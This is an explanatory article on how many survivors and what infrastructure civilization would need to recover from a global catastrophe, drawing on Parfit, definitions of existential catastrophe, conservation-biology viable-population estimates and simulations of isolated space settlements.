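# What Population and Infrastructure Civilization Would Need to Recover from a Global Catastrophe

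## What counts as recovery and what counts as an existential catastrophe

Researchers who study recovery from global catastrophe ask what would happen to the survivors if a nuclear war, a pandemic or another disaster killed much of the world's population and broke the systems that supply food, water and power. They want to know how many people would have to survive, and with what skills and equipment, for their descendants to rebuild an industrial civilization. Because nobody has observed a worldwide collapse, they borrow methods from conservation biology, genetics, archaeology, engineering and economics. The field is small. Introducing a 2013 paper by Timothy Maher and Seth Baum, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US research organisation, wrote that researchers had done a lot of work on the nature and prevention of global catastrophes but had neglected the survivors.

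### Parfit's three outcomes

Much of the interest in recovery comes from moral philosophy. In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. He believed the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was very much greater.

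Parfit's reason was the length of the future. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. Parfit expected people with different values to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would count the lost happiness of everyone who would never live. People who care more about science, art and progress towards a just world would regret losing the achievements of later centuries, which could be the highest of all.

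This reasoning distinguishes the two wars only if the survivors of the smaller one rebuild and humanity still has a long future. Parfit gave no argument that the surviving one per cent, about 80 million people at today's population, would rebuild, and his comparison changes a good deal if they might not.

Suppose that the long future after peace is worth 1 and a future without recovery is worth almost nothing, leaving aside the deaths in the war itself. If the survivors are certain to recover, a war that kills 99% of people destroys almost none of the future's value, and killing the last 1% destroys all of it, which matches Parfit's conclusion that the second difference is greater. If the chance of recovery is 50%, the war that kills 99% already destroys half of the future's expected value (its value weighted by its probability), and killing the last 1% destroys the other half, so the two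 differences are equal. If recovery is unlikely, the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, as most people believed and Parfit denied, though their reason was probably a different one.

A utilitarian could object that a future without recovery is worth more than almost nothing, since even a modest farming population would produce a great many lives over hundreds of millions of years. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) doubted that a small population would last that long. It might survive for many generations, as people have on remote islands, but it would be unlikely to avoid a fatal disaster for thousands or millions of years. For a small group, then, failure to recover may amount to delayed extinction. A population of many millions of farmers would be harder to wipe out.

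### Catastrophe, collapse and recovery

A global catastrophe is an event that does severe harm across the world, whether or not people later recover. Most researchers use the term in roughly this broad sense. Baum (2018) describes research on global catastrophes as the study of extreme harm to global human civilization, with human extinction as the limiting case.

A collapse is the failure, nearly everywhere and for at least months, of government and of industrial food, water and power supply. The EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse* page uses a looser definition: a drastic and extended fall, across essentially the whole world, in population or in political, economic or social complexity. A pandemic that killed half of humanity while governments, farms and power stations kept running would be a collapse by the Forum's definition, but a global catastrophe without a collapse by the narrower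 one. Its survivors would have far less to rebuild than the survivors of a collapse in the narrower sense.

Civilization has recovered when it has industrial technology again and its knowledge is growing. It does not need the same states, borders or institutions as before. A society that keeps salvaged machines running but cannot make new ones or work out how to improve them has not recovered, because its knowledge is not growing.

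*How long until recovery after collapse?*, part of a running literature review on societal collapse, treats recovery time as depending on how complex the society was, how much of that complexity it lost, and what level it wants to return to. Survivors who still farm have less to rebuild because they do not have to repeat the change from foraging to settled life.

Baum and colleagues give the fullest map of the possible paths. They define a long-term trajectory as the path civilization takes over the entire period in which it could exist, and they count as human civilization any civilization that descends from the present human population, even one led by another species or by machines. They sort trajectories into four classes:

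- status quo trajectories, in which civilization stays broadly as it is
- catastrophe trajectories, in which one or more events do it significant harm
- technological transformation trajectories, in which radical breakthroughs put it on a different course
- astronomical trajectories, in which it expands beyond Earth.

They think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, if only because the Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable. A catastrophe would therefore probably take away a future different from today's world. A society that recovered to the present level and then stayed there for good would still have lost whatever might have come next.

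In the catastrophe class, people may die out, survive without agriculture or industry, or keep agriculture but lose industry. Survivors in either state may remain there, recover, or suffer another catastrophe. Those who recover may go on to achieve the same technological breakthroughs and expansion into space that were open to the earlier civilization.

This scheme centers on agriculture because it is hard to imagine an advanced civilization without it. Survivors might never lose agriculture, might lose it and redevelop it, or might die out without regaining it. Baum and colleagues give reasons why redevelopment might come early or late. The first generations would remember that farming works, and could still find modern crops and livestock, which produce far more than their wild ancestors and may disappear if nobody tends them. But they could also inherit salty soils and thin topsoil, which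 would improve only with time. Climate matters too, because farming arose in the warm and unusually stable period of the last 10,000 years or so, and people with much the same mental abilities had lived through earlier periods without developing it.

### When a catastrophe is existential

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. An existential risk is the chance of such an event. This wording is based on that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 described outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He later specified premature extinction, which excludes the extinction of a species that has already survived for a very long time. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis lists these definitions alongside a shorter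 one by the philosopher Toby Ord: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) divides existential catastrophes by what becomes locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world whose civilization is intact but in a terrible form, with little or no value.

Under these definitions, severity alone does not make a collapse existential. The EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* page requires it to be global, and Bostrom's wording requires the loss to be permanent. As Convergence Analysis notes, Ord also includes cases where some remote chance of recovery remains, and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague.

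Permanence is awkward to use as a test because nobody alive at the time can observe it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under this definition, the survivors of a war could never be sure whether they had lived through one, since the answer would depend on what their descendants managed to do. Greaves also considers defining it as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which she thinks may be close to the best available definition. She suggests that either 90% or 50% would be a reasonable reading of "large".

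These tests can classify the same war differently. Suppose a war leaves the survivors with a 90% chance of rebuilding, but they fail. The war was an existential catastrophe judged by its outcome, but not by the expected-value test, because it reduced the expected value of the future by only about a tenth. The expected-value test is more useful for planning, because evidence about survivors, tools and skills can help planners estimate the chance of recovery, but they can't know the final outcome in advance.

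In an unrecovered collapse, people survive but never regain industrial civilization. In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of a catastrophe that brings down civilization and ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. Rebuilding is impossible in that case, but the term also covers survivors who could have rebuilt and never did, because of bad luck, repeated disasters or lack of interest.

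Permanent disempowerment is an outcome in which people survive but permanently lose any real say over the future. Ord does not use the phrase, but he described the idea to Fitch. He compared humans with chimpanzees, an intelligent species at the mercy of another, and asked whether people would stay in control of their future alongside much more capable AI. He also described "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime, which is a different case because a few people still make the decisions.

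A disempowered population might have full granaries, working power stations and nothing to rebuild, so the number of survivors is a poor guide to whether the outcome is an existential catastrophe. People also disagree about how bad this outcome would be. Greaves argues that if intelligent, sentient successors replaced humans as the dominant species, it need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Someone who values human self-government for its own sake would reject this view.

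### Three thresholds

There are at least three answers to how many survivors would be enough, because "enough" can mean enough to avoid extinction, to run industry, or to have a future as good as the one lost. People often confuse these meanings and use a number for one as the answer to another.

Avoiding extinction requires enough people to form a lasting population. Baum and colleagues point out that this depends on how many survivors live close enough together to have children with one another, and on whether their ages and sexes allow it, rather than on the worldwide total. A thousand people in one valley might therefore last when a thousand scattered among bunkers would not. The evidence comes from conservation biology, simulated settlements and human DNA, and it does not show whether the same people could recover technologies such as iron smelting.

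Industry needs both people and equipment, so the number of survivors is a poor guide to recovery unless we also know what equipment is left. A pandemic would leave factories, libraries and power lines in place, while a nuclear war would probably destroy the cities of the countries it struck. The same number of survivors might therefore recover after the pandemic but not after the war. Recovery also depends on the grace period, which is how long survivors can live on stored food, fuel and goods before they must produce their own. A longer grace period gives them more time to learn trades that few people now practise. The evidence on these questions comes from archaeology, experiments on how groups keep or lose skills, and engineering and economic studies.

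It is harder to say what population would lead to a future as good as the one lost. Survivors could fully restore industry and still suffer an existential catastrophe if they lived under a permanent tyranny. Their future could also be permanently but only somewhat worse. Convergence Analysis does not count such losses as existential catastrophes, but adds that they may still be important. Recovery in this sense is therefore measured as a probability or a share of value lost. The measure depends partly on ethics, since different theories hold that what matters is everyone's total quality of life, the average, or the quality of life of the worst off. No past case shows the long-run future after a worldwide collapse, so estimates have to rely on expert judgement and argument. Baum and colleagues found that earlier writers had argued for giving priority to preventing extinction, or to preventing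 any catastrophe with lasting effects on civilization, generally without careful empirical study of the paths that might follow.

Most published figures concern the threshold for avoiding extinction, and discussions of them use terms from biology. A founder population is the small group from which a larger, isolated population descends. A bottleneck is a period when a population is very small, which leaves traces in its descendants' DNA. Inbreeding depression is the loss of health and fertility caused by mating between relatives.

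Census size is the number of living people in a population. Effective population size is the size of an idealized population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. It is usually well below the census size, so treating a required effective size as a headcount will usually underestimate how many people are needed. Minimum viable population is the smallest population with a stated chance of lasting for a stated time. Biologists generally require a chance above 90% over many generations, and a stricter standard or a longer period would raise the minimum.

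## How small a population can be and still last: estimates from conservation biology

Biologists estimate minimum viable populations to judge how many animals or plants a threatened species needs. The idea goes back to the American ecologist Mark Shaffer, who in 1981 defined the minimum as the smallest isolated population with a 99% chance of surviving for 1,000 years despite the foreseeable effects of chance, genetic decline and natural catastrophes. Shaffer chose the two figures "tentatively and arbitrarily", according to Flather, Hayward and colleagues in *Minimum viable populations* (2011), because acceptable risk is partly for society to decide. Most later studies used an easier standard, a 95% chance of surviving for 50 to 100 years.

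The gap between the two standards is larger than it looks. The course text *Conservation of small populations* explains that extinction times roughly follow an exponential distribution, so a population whose size and surroundings stay the same faces about the same risk in every century. If it has a 95% chance of surviving one century, it has only a 60% chance of surviving ten. Shaffer's standard allows a risk of about 0.1% per century, compared with 5% under the other standard. Even that risk is high over the long future that concerned Parfit. A population that only just met Shaffer's standard, and never grew, would have about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a million years. This fits the suggestion by Baum and colleagues that a small group's failure to recover may amount to delayed extinction.

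Estimates of the minimum viable population usually describe a population that stays near the most its habitat can support, such as an endangered species in a reserve. After a collapse, a population of survivors with empty farmland around them could grow. If it did, its starting size would matter mainly for the first few generations.

### Chance, bad years and disasters

Small populations face four main threats. Chance births and deaths can wipe out a tiny group. For example, ten people might have only sons, or lose their last two women of childbearing age in separate accidents. In a population of thousands, these chance events average out. Bad years, such as droughts and hard winters, raise everyone's risk of dying at the same time, so a large population gives less protection against them. Disasters are rarer and kill a large part of the population at once. Genetic decline happens more slowly,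 through inbreeding and the loss of genetic variety.

In *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, Lande (1993) calculated how much being larger protects a population against the first three threats. In his model, a population grows at a constant average rate until it reaches K, the largest number its surroundings can support. He added one threat at a time and calculated T, the average time to extinction.

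If a population tends to grow and faces only chance births and deaths, its average time to extinction, T, rises almost exponentially with the largest population its environment can support, K. The risk therefore falls quickly as K increases. A larger population gives less protection against bad years. T is then roughly proportional to K^c, where c = 2r/V − 1, r is the average yearly growth rate and V is its variance from year to year. If growth averages 1% a year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, V is 0.01 and c is 1, so doubling K only doubles T. With occasional disasters, T also rises as a power of K, and Lande found no general rule for whether disasters or bad years are the greater danger.

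If the standard deviation is 20 points, the population shrinks in the long run even though growth still averages 1% a year, because gains and losses of the same percentage do not cancel out. A population of 100 that loses 20% and then gains 20% ends up at 96. The long-run growth rate is r − V/2, which here is −1%.

If the long-run growth rate is negative, a larger population lasts only a little longer, because the average time to extinction rises only with the logarithm of the carrying capacity. At a steady decline of 1% a year, 1,000 people would shrink to one in about 690 years, and 10,000 people in about 920. Several hundred survivors who can feed their children may therefore have better prospects than ten thousand who can't. Lande concluded, contrary to earlier authors, that a population of modest size can last a long time if its long-run growth rate is clearly positive.

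According to a National Academies Press volume on endangered species, a population of N individuals whose births and deaths balance on average lasts about N generations if chance births and deaths are the only threat. For 100 people, that would be about 2,500 years, taking a generation as 25 years. Real populations of that size are less secure. *Genetics and Demography in Biological Conservation* (Lande, 1988) notes that above about 100 individuals, bad years are generally a greater threat than chance births and deaths. It cites evidence from island birds, whose populations die out far faster than chance births and deaths would predict, except when they are very small.

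### Inbreeding and the loss of genetic diversity

People carry two copies of most genes, and many harmful variants do little damage as long as the other copy works. Children of related parents are more likely to inherit the same harmful variant from both parents. In a small closed population everyone eventually becomes related, so avoiding marriage between cousins only delays the problem.

Geneticists measure this with the inbreeding coefficient F, the chance that a person's two copies of a gene both descend from a single copy in the founding generation. An idealized population of effective size Ne has 2Ne copies of each gene, so two copies drawn at random for a child have a 1/(2Ne) chance of coming from the same one. Inbreeding therefore rises by 1/(2Ne) in the first generation, and by that fraction of the remaining diversity in each later one. After t generations the share of diversity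 left is

(1 − 1/(2Ne))^t = 1 − F.

*Genetics in conservation management* (Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook, 2014) uses this formula for populations that mate at random and receive no newcomers. Diversity here means heterozygosity, the share of genes at which an individual's two copies differ.

An unequal number of men and women lowers Ne. Every child has one father and one mother, so if there are few men, those few supply half of the next generation's genes. With Nm men and Nf women,

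Ne = 4NmNf/(Nm + Nf).

A group of 100 adult survivors, 20 men and 80 women, would have an effective size of 4 × 20 × 80/100 = 64. The effective size would be lower if some people had many children while others had none, and could be higher only if family sizes were more equal than chance would make them.

If the group does not grow and Ne stays at 64, it keeps 99.2% of its original genetic diversity after one generation, 96.2% after five, and 92.5% after ten, or about 250 years. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the survivors would have roughly as many sons as daughters. If Ne rose to 100 from the second generation on, about 95% would remain after ten generations. Very unequal family sizes would lower the figure. With an Ne of 23, only 80% would remain.

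Fast growth reduces the total loss of genetic diversity because larger generations lose a smaller share. If Ne starts at 64 and doubles every generation, the second generation loses half as large a share as the first, the third a quarter, and so on. The total loss never much exceeds twice the first generation's, and about 98.4% of the diversity remains after ten generations. By then the original 100 people have about 100,000 descendants. Doubling every generation means growth of about 2.8% a year, or roughly four surviving children per couple once the numbers of men and women are equal. That would be hard for people who have just lost modern medicine and farming.

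The same pattern holds for much smaller groups. Memorial University's *Effect of Bottlenecks on heterozygosity* describes a 1975 model of populations that start with two or ten individuals. In the model, a population that starts with ten and doubles every generation loses very little heterozygosity. The loss is severe only when a population starts with two and grows slowly, because each further generation spent below ten acts as another bottleneck.

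But heterozygosity can make a bottleneck look milder than it was. A population reduced to two people for one generation keeps 75% of it on average, even though two people can carry at most four versions of any gene. Rare variants are lost much more easily. If one gene copy in 1,000 carries a certain variant, there is an 82% chance that none of 100 random survivors has it. Some of these losses would be beneficial, but others might remove resistance to a future disease. *Ne Does Not Provide Sufficient Information on Allelic Variation* (2026) warns that rare variants can keep disappearing after a severe bottleneck, and that biologists should not estimate Ne from a recovered headcount. A population of 100,000 descended from 100 people still has much of the genetic makeup of a small one.

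### The 50/500 rule

The best-known genetic thresholds date from 1980, when the geneticists Ian Franklin and Michael Soulé proposed an effective population size (Ne) of 50 to avoid inbreeding depression in the short term. Franklin also proposed 500 to keep a population able to evolve indefinitely. Both numbers are effective sizes, not headcounts.

The figure of 50 came from animal breeders' opinions and limited data on domestic and laboratory animals. It corresponds to a rise in inbreeding of about 1% a generation, and Frankham and colleagues report that it was meant to apply for about five generations. The figure of 500 comes from a balance between mutation, which adds variation, and chance, which removes 1/(2Ne) of it each generation. If mutation adds a thousandth of the existing variation per generation, gains equal losses at Ne = 500.

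Frankham and colleagues argued for doubling both numbers. Their case for 100 uses "lethal equivalents", a measure of hidden genetic harm. One lethal equivalent would cause one death on average if inbreeding exposed all of it. A review of wild populations had put the average at 12 per individual, counting effects on both survival and fertility. Five generations at Ne = 50 raise F to about 5%, which lowers fitness by about 26% with 12 lethal equivalents. They thought a loss of 10% was tolerable. They calculated that this requires an Ne of 142, but settled on "at least 100" because the data were limited and natural selection removes some harmful variants as inbreeding exposes them. Without that selection, fitness would still fall by about 14% at Ne = 100.

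The estimate for long-term evolution is based on variation that affects survival and reproduction, where new mutations are mostly harmful. Theory suggests that a population needs an effective size (Ne) of about 1,000 to keep nearly as much of this variation as a very large one. In experiments consistent with this, fruit fly populations kept at Ne = 500 for 51 to 67 generations carried fewer visible mutations than flies recently caught from the wild population they came from.

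The 50/500 values are genetic goals, and Flather and colleagues wrote that they have little direct connection with extinction risk. Lande had already argued that problems with births, deaths and habitat usually threaten a wild population sooner than genetic problems do. He also thought that gradual inbreeding does less permanent harm than people assume, because selection removes many of the most harmful variants. Frankham and colleagues answered that inbreeding does contribute to real extinctions, citing an experiment on a wildflower in which 5% more inbreeding raised the share of populations that died out from 25% to 69%. Both points can be true, because a group that starves within a decade dies out before inbreeding can do much harm, while one that survives for two centuries without growing will probably suffer from it.

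### From effective size to a number of people

To turn these thresholds into headcounts, we need the ratio of Ne to N. Frankham and colleagues used an average of 0.1 to 0.2 for wild species, and the UN's biodiversity framework uses 0.1 as a rule of thumb. More recent work suggests that 0.1 is too low for most species. Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, traces the low figure to a statistical mistake. The older studies divided the harmonic mean of Ne, which gives great weight to small values, by the ordinary average of N. In one of his examples, the true ratio is 0.4 in every generation, but this method gives 0.11 because the population fluctuates.

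Two large reviews that Waples considers more reliable found medians of 0.23 and 0.24. The table applies three ratios to the four thresholds. All figures are for adults only, so the total population would have to be considerably larger if it included many children.

| Genetic goal | Ne | Adults if the ratio is 0.1 | Adults if the ratio is 0.23 | Adults if the ratio is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short term, original rule | 50 | 500 | 217 | 100 |
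| Short term, Frankham and colleagues | 100 | 1,000 | 435 | 200 |
| Long term, original rule | 500 | 5,000 | 2,174 | 1,000 |
| Long term, Frankham and colleagues | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4,348 | 2,000 |

The minimum of 100 to 1,000 people that some forecasts of collapse assume is therefore close to the short-term genetic goals and mostly well below the long-term ones.

The ratio of effective population size (Ne) to headcount (N) varies among human societies because it depends on how people form families. Waples shows that unequal family sizes usually lower Ne more than unequal numbers of men and women. A population with 30% of one sex and 70% of the other has an Ne of 84% of its headcount. For family size, the approximate formula is Ne/N = 2/(1 + φ), where φ is the variance in the number of children divided by the mean. If the variance is four times the mean, the ratio drops to 0.4. A settlement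 where most couples raised similar numbers of children might have a ratio above 0.5, while one where a few powerful men fathered most of the children could have a far lower one. The ratio can be extremely low in farm animals. *Framework for assessing genetic variation in livestock* (2026) cites a median of 0.03 across more than 500 breeds, so survivors' herds might be more inbred than their numbers suggest.

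### The search for a general minimum

Genetic rules leave out most of what kills small populations. Population viability analysis is broader. Researchers simulate births, deaths and random setbacks many times and count how often the population dies out, then vary its starting size until it survives often enough. In *Minimum viable population size*, Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007) gathered 30 years of published estimates for 212 species from 141 sources. Most of the estimates came from this kind of model or from related methods.

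The estimates could not be compared directly because some were for a 90% chance of survival and others for 99%, over very different periods. Traill and colleagues fitted a statistical model to measure how these choices affected the estimates, then adjusted them all to a 99% chance of surviving for 40 generations, with inbreeding and catastrophes included. For humans, 40 generations is about 1,000 years, so this happens to match Shaffer's standard.

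In their equation, the minimum population depends heavily on how it is defined. Raising the required chance of survival from 95% to 99% multiplies the minimum by about 2.5, and extending the period from four generations to 40 multiplies it by 2.7. Including inbreeding multiplies it by 3.4, and including catastrophes multiplies it by 1.5. Together, these changes would raise the estimate for the same species from 115 individuals to about 4,200.

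The median minimum population was 4,169 individuals after adjustment and 3,299 before. For the 95 mammal species, the adjusted median was 3,876. Traill and colleagues found that body weight and generation length hardly helped to predict a species' minimum, and concluded that it depends on each population's circumstances. A follow-up paper, Traill (2010), described these minimums as thresholds below which extinction becomes more likely, and recommended managing for at least 5,000 adults. A popular article then called 5,000 a "magic number".

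Flather and colleagues objected that the data did not support such a number. The model behind the adjustment explained only 6.3% of the variation among the estimates. Even after adjustment, estimates ranged from 630 to 11,919 for the mountain gorilla and from 395 to 44,259 for the grizzly bear. Among species with several estimates, the highest was typically about 15 times the lowest. Traill and colleagues had found no clear differences between kinds of species, but the estimates varied so much within each kind that real differences would have been hard to detect.

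The choice of populations also affects the median. In a related study of 1,198 populations, the median minimum was 1,181, but it fell to 355 when Flather and colleagues kept only the populations that were roughly stable. Many of the others were already declining, often because of hunting or habitat loss, and larger numbers would not have solved that. Flather and colleagues wanted to show how easily the median changes, not to argue for a lower target.

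Brook, Bradshaw, Traill and Frankham replied in *Minimum viable population* (2011) that they had never claimed a universal number. They defended rules of thumb because most threatened species have no good population model and decisions about them can't wait. They also pointed out that Flather and colleagues themselves expected long-term survival to need several populations "totalling thousands (not hundreds) of individuals". Flather and colleagues responded that the reply had not answered their technical criticisms.

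The critics have the stronger case on the statistics, and the defenders largely concede in their reply that no single threshold exists. Both sides still share a rough expectation that wild species generally need thousands of individuals to last for many generations. The figure of 4,169 is the middle of a very wide range of estimates, and it is not an estimate of how many people humanity would need.

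The chance of survival falls gradually as a population shrinks below the threshold. Run backwards, the adjusting equation shows that if 4,169 individuals have a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations, half that number have a 96% chance and a tenth have an 89% chance. The equation is unreliable for very small groups, since it gives 42 individuals an implausible 81% chance. But the gradual decline is realistic, because each of the four threats grows steadily worse as numbers fall. Frankham and colleagues also wrote that populations with an Ne below 1,000 are "not doomed to extinction in the short to medium term", though they gradually lose the ability to adapt. The Puerto Rican parrot, an example given by Flather and colleagues, was increasing with only tens of mature birds, while the passenger pigeon died out after numbering in the billions.

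### What carries over to people

Humans breed slowly, so a second disaster is more likely to strike them before they have recovered from the first than it is for faster-breeding species. A human population cut in half takes about 70 years to regain its numbers at 1% growth a year, and 35 years at 2%. Mice could recover from the same loss within a season or two. But long generations also delay genetic decline. Five human generations take about 125 years, which gives a population time to grow large enough to limit that decline.

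Cooperation helps mainly by making bad years less severe. In Lande's model, a population that grows by 1% in an average year shrinks over the long run if the standard deviation of its annual growth is 20 percentage points, but grows by 0.5% a year if it is 10. Stored grain and help from neighbours could make that sort of difference. But relying on cooperation is also a weakness in very small groups. Lande describes how social animals can fare worse below a certain number because they can no longer defend themselves as a group or find mates. Ten people might be unable to farm, nurse the sick and bring up children all at once, even with plenty of land. Simulations of isolated settlements test this more directly than animal data.

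Medicine could save many mothers and infants, including children with inherited disorders, but survivors of a collapse would lose much of it. Frankham and colleagues note that inbreeding generally does more harm in stressful wild conditions than in captivity. Modern people live in protected conditions closer to captivity, so inbreeding might harm survivors more than medical data from rich countries suggest. However, the estimate of 12 lethal equivalents comes from wild species and may not fit humans, for whom real founder populations provide better evidence.

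Wide dispersal is probably humanity's greatest advantage over most threatened species, since few disasters would strike every inhabited region equally hard. But survivors could end up in groups too small or isolated to find partners. Fairly little migration between groups would remedy the genetic part of that problem. Waples simulated ten populations, each with an effective size of 100. Each settled at a heterozygosity of about 0.17 when completely isolated. One migrant per generation raised this to about 0.56, not far below the 0.67 expected if all ten mixed freely. Even one migrant every ten generations doubled the isolated figure. Villages that occasionally took in a newcomer could therefore keep much of the diversity of a larger population, although each village could still starve or die out in an epidemic.

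People can also choose partners to avoid inbreeding, which other animals do only to a limited extent. Zoo managers do this for captive animals, using family records and genetic tests. Waples warns that avoiding relatives brings only short-term benefits in a small closed population, because soon no unrelated partners are left. Keeping family sizes equal helps more, since it raises Ne. For the 20 men and 80 women, that would mean that each man fathered about the same number of children and as many women as possible had children. Unlike zoo animals, survivors would have to agree to such a plan and keep it up for generations.

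## Simulations of isolated human settlements

Most calculations of a minimum human population come from research on space settlement. A voyage to another star could take centuries, every passenger adds mass and cost, and nobody can join on the way, so designers want to know how small a closed population can be. The same methods also apply to Earth. 21st Century Tech's *What is the Magic Number Needed by Humans to Colonize Another Planet?* quotes the astrophysicist Frédéric Marin, who wrote one of the main simulation programs, as saying that his program could also compute a group's survival rate "after a local or global catastrophe".

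### How the simulations work

The formulas in the previous section treat a population as a single number. An agent-based simulation follows each person separately. Marin (2017), in *HERITAGE*, describes a program of this kind, which is also called HERITAGE. It begins by creating a crew. Each person gets a sex, an age and a date of death, which the program draws at random around a life expectancy of 85 for women and 79 for men. One woman in ten is infertile, and each fertile woman gets a number of children she may have. The program then repeats these steps for every year of the voyage:

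1. If a disaster is due, it removes a set share of the crew, usually 30%.
2. It removes everyone who has reached their date of death, and occasionally someone else, to represent accidents and sudden illness.
3. For each woman of permitted age, it picks a man at random and checks that both are fertile and that their child would not be more inbred than the rules allow. A suitable pair has a 75% chance of conceiving that year.
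4. It adds the newborns and makes everyone a year older.

Because chance affects almost every step, a single run proves little. Marin repeated each voyage 100 times.

### From 98 people to 44,000

In 2003, the anthropologist John Moore made an early estimate of the crew needed for a 200-year space voyage, using a program he had written to study how small prehistoric bands spread across the world. According to Marin, Moore concluded that the voyage needed 150 to 180 people, but *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives his range as 80 to 150. The crew would be young couples who put off having children until late in the women's fertile years. This lengthens the generations, which preserves genetic diversity, and leaves fewer children and old people to support at any one time. Moore expected the travelers to return to Earth and marry into a much larger population, so they didn't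 need to be capable of founding a new one.

Another anthropologist, Cameron Smith, arrived at far higher numbers in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014). He proposed 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage of about 150 years and considered 40,000 a safe figure. He wanted the crew to arrive with a breeding population of about 10,000, which he thought was normal for humans, even if at least one severe catastrophe struck on the way. Hein and colleagues explain that he worked backwards from that target, allowing for mutation, migration, natural selection and the random loss of genetic variants. He also drew on minimum viable populations for animals, so his estimate shares some of their uncertainty.

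Smith's paper also included simulations, in which about 2,000 people could last for some centuries. He recommended a larger population because a ship has no neighbors who could resettle it after a disaster. In one set of runs, several separate populations began with 1,000 people each and had room for just under 6,000. One collapsed after a random catastrophe left too few people of the right age and sex to form couples.

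Marin simulated crews of 150 and 14,000 under rules like Moore's. Women could give birth only between 35 and 40, fertile women had two children on average, and a disaster in year 75 killed 30% of each crew. After 200 years, the crew of 150 had shrunk to about 56, and about a fifth of them were inbred. The crew of 14,000 had shrunk to about 6,200, with almost no inbreeding.

Both crews lost around 60% of their people, and crew size had little effect on that share. If a tenth of women are infertile and the rest have two children each, the average is 1.8 children per woman, so each generation is about a tenth smaller than the last. Five such generations and one disaster that kills 30% would leave about 41% of a crew of any size.

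*Computing the Minimal Crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) applied these rules to a longer simulated voyage of 6,300 years, the time a ship would need to reach the nearest star at the speed of NASA's fastest probe. A crew of 150 died out about a tenth of the way through, and a crew of 14,000 died out around the year 1,300. The larger crew was almost 100 times the size of the smaller one but lasted only about twice as long, which is close to what Lande's logarithmic rule for shrinking populations predicts.

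Marin and Beluffi therefore let the birth rules change every year on their simulated ship, which holds 500 people. While fewer than 450 are aboard, each woman may have three children on average. At 450, new pregnancies stop until deaths make room. When only people aged 35–40 could have children, the population still died out because too few people were the right age at the same time. Marin and Beluffi had to widen the range to at least 33–40, and chose 32–40 for later runs.

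They then banned all births to related parents and tried crews of different sizes, again with 100 runs each. No crew with fewer than 14 couples completed the voyage. With 25 couples, 50% of runs succeeded, give or take 15 percentage points. The success rate was 94–98% for crews of 68 or more people, and all runs succeeded with 98 people. Even 100 successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

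The early period is the most dangerous. In ten sample runs with 60 people, three crews died out within the first thousand years and the other seven grew to fill the ship. A disaster that killed 30% of the people in year 2500 did the surviving crews no lasting harm, because by then they had plenty of couples. Marin and Beluffi accept that an earlier disaster could be fatal, but they did not test one.

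The ban on inbreeding is too strict, because many of the failures were crews that died out when the rules stopped the remaining couples from having children. When Marin and Beluffi allowed inbreeding of up to 10%, crews of 60 reached their destination without trouble. The ban is also too lenient, because the program can only be excluding couples whose shared ancestors are fairly recent. In a closed population of 450, every couple would share ancestors within a few hundred years. By the formula in the previous section, a population with an effective size of 450 would lose about 18% of its genetic diversity over 6,300 years. Marin and Beluffi left out mutation, selection and the random loss of variants, and called 98 a "lower limit".

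Smith and Marin also co-wrote the 2020 review by Hein and colleagues, which took a middle position. The review accepted that a few hundred people could last for centuries or even millennia if they chose partners carefully, but considered them vulnerable until their numbers grew. It proposed linked villages of about 1,000 people, which could exchange marriage partners and isolate themselves during an epidemic. Hein and colleagues chose this design out of caution and did not calculate it as a minimum.

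### Enough hands to do the work

HERITAGE assumes that the ship runs itself or needs only very simple maintenance. A labor model for a Mars settlement instead calculates whether the settlers would have enough working hours to make everything they need if help from Earth stopped. It does not simulate births, deaths or inbreeding.

The model's time budget assumes that people spend about ten hours a day sleeping, eating and washing, and that a quarter of the population is unproductive, mainly because of children and old people. It then puts the time available for work at 31.25% of all hours, or 7.5 hours per person per day. This seems to be an arithmetical slip, because 7.5 is three-quarters of those ten hours rather than of the 14 that remain. Using the 14 hours would give 10.5. "Work" here includes raising children, preparing meals, and some sport and entertainment.

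The other side of the budget is the hours needed for farming and life support, energy, industry, building and social life. Larger groups need fewer hours per person because they can share equipment and specialize. The model represents this with a sharing factor, n^α, where n is the number of settlers and α is between 0 and 1. If a lone settler would need r hours a year for an activity, each member of a group needs r/n^α. For oxygen production α is 0.7, which gives a factor of about 25 for 100 people, so a job that would take one person 1,000 hours a year would take each of the 100 about 40 hours. For building a new habitat α is 0.3, so a group of ten only halves the hours per person.

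The working hours needed per person fall as the group grows, while the hours available per person stay the same. The two are equal at 110 settlers, which is the model's minimum. At that size, social activities such as childcare, health care and culture take up half of the working time.

Correcting the slip would lower the minimum, to between about 35 and 70 people if the hours needed per person fell with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.7, as in the two examples. The hours are rough guesses, though, so the true figure could also be higher than 110. The model treats everyone's hours as interchangeable and does not account for whether anyone knows how to make glass or deliver a baby. It also assumes that settlers could make solar cells and space suits without computers. Even then, they would have only a few basic industries, far short of an industrial economy.

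The figures of 98 and 110 are close by coincidence, since the first depends on finding unrelated partners and the second on working hours.

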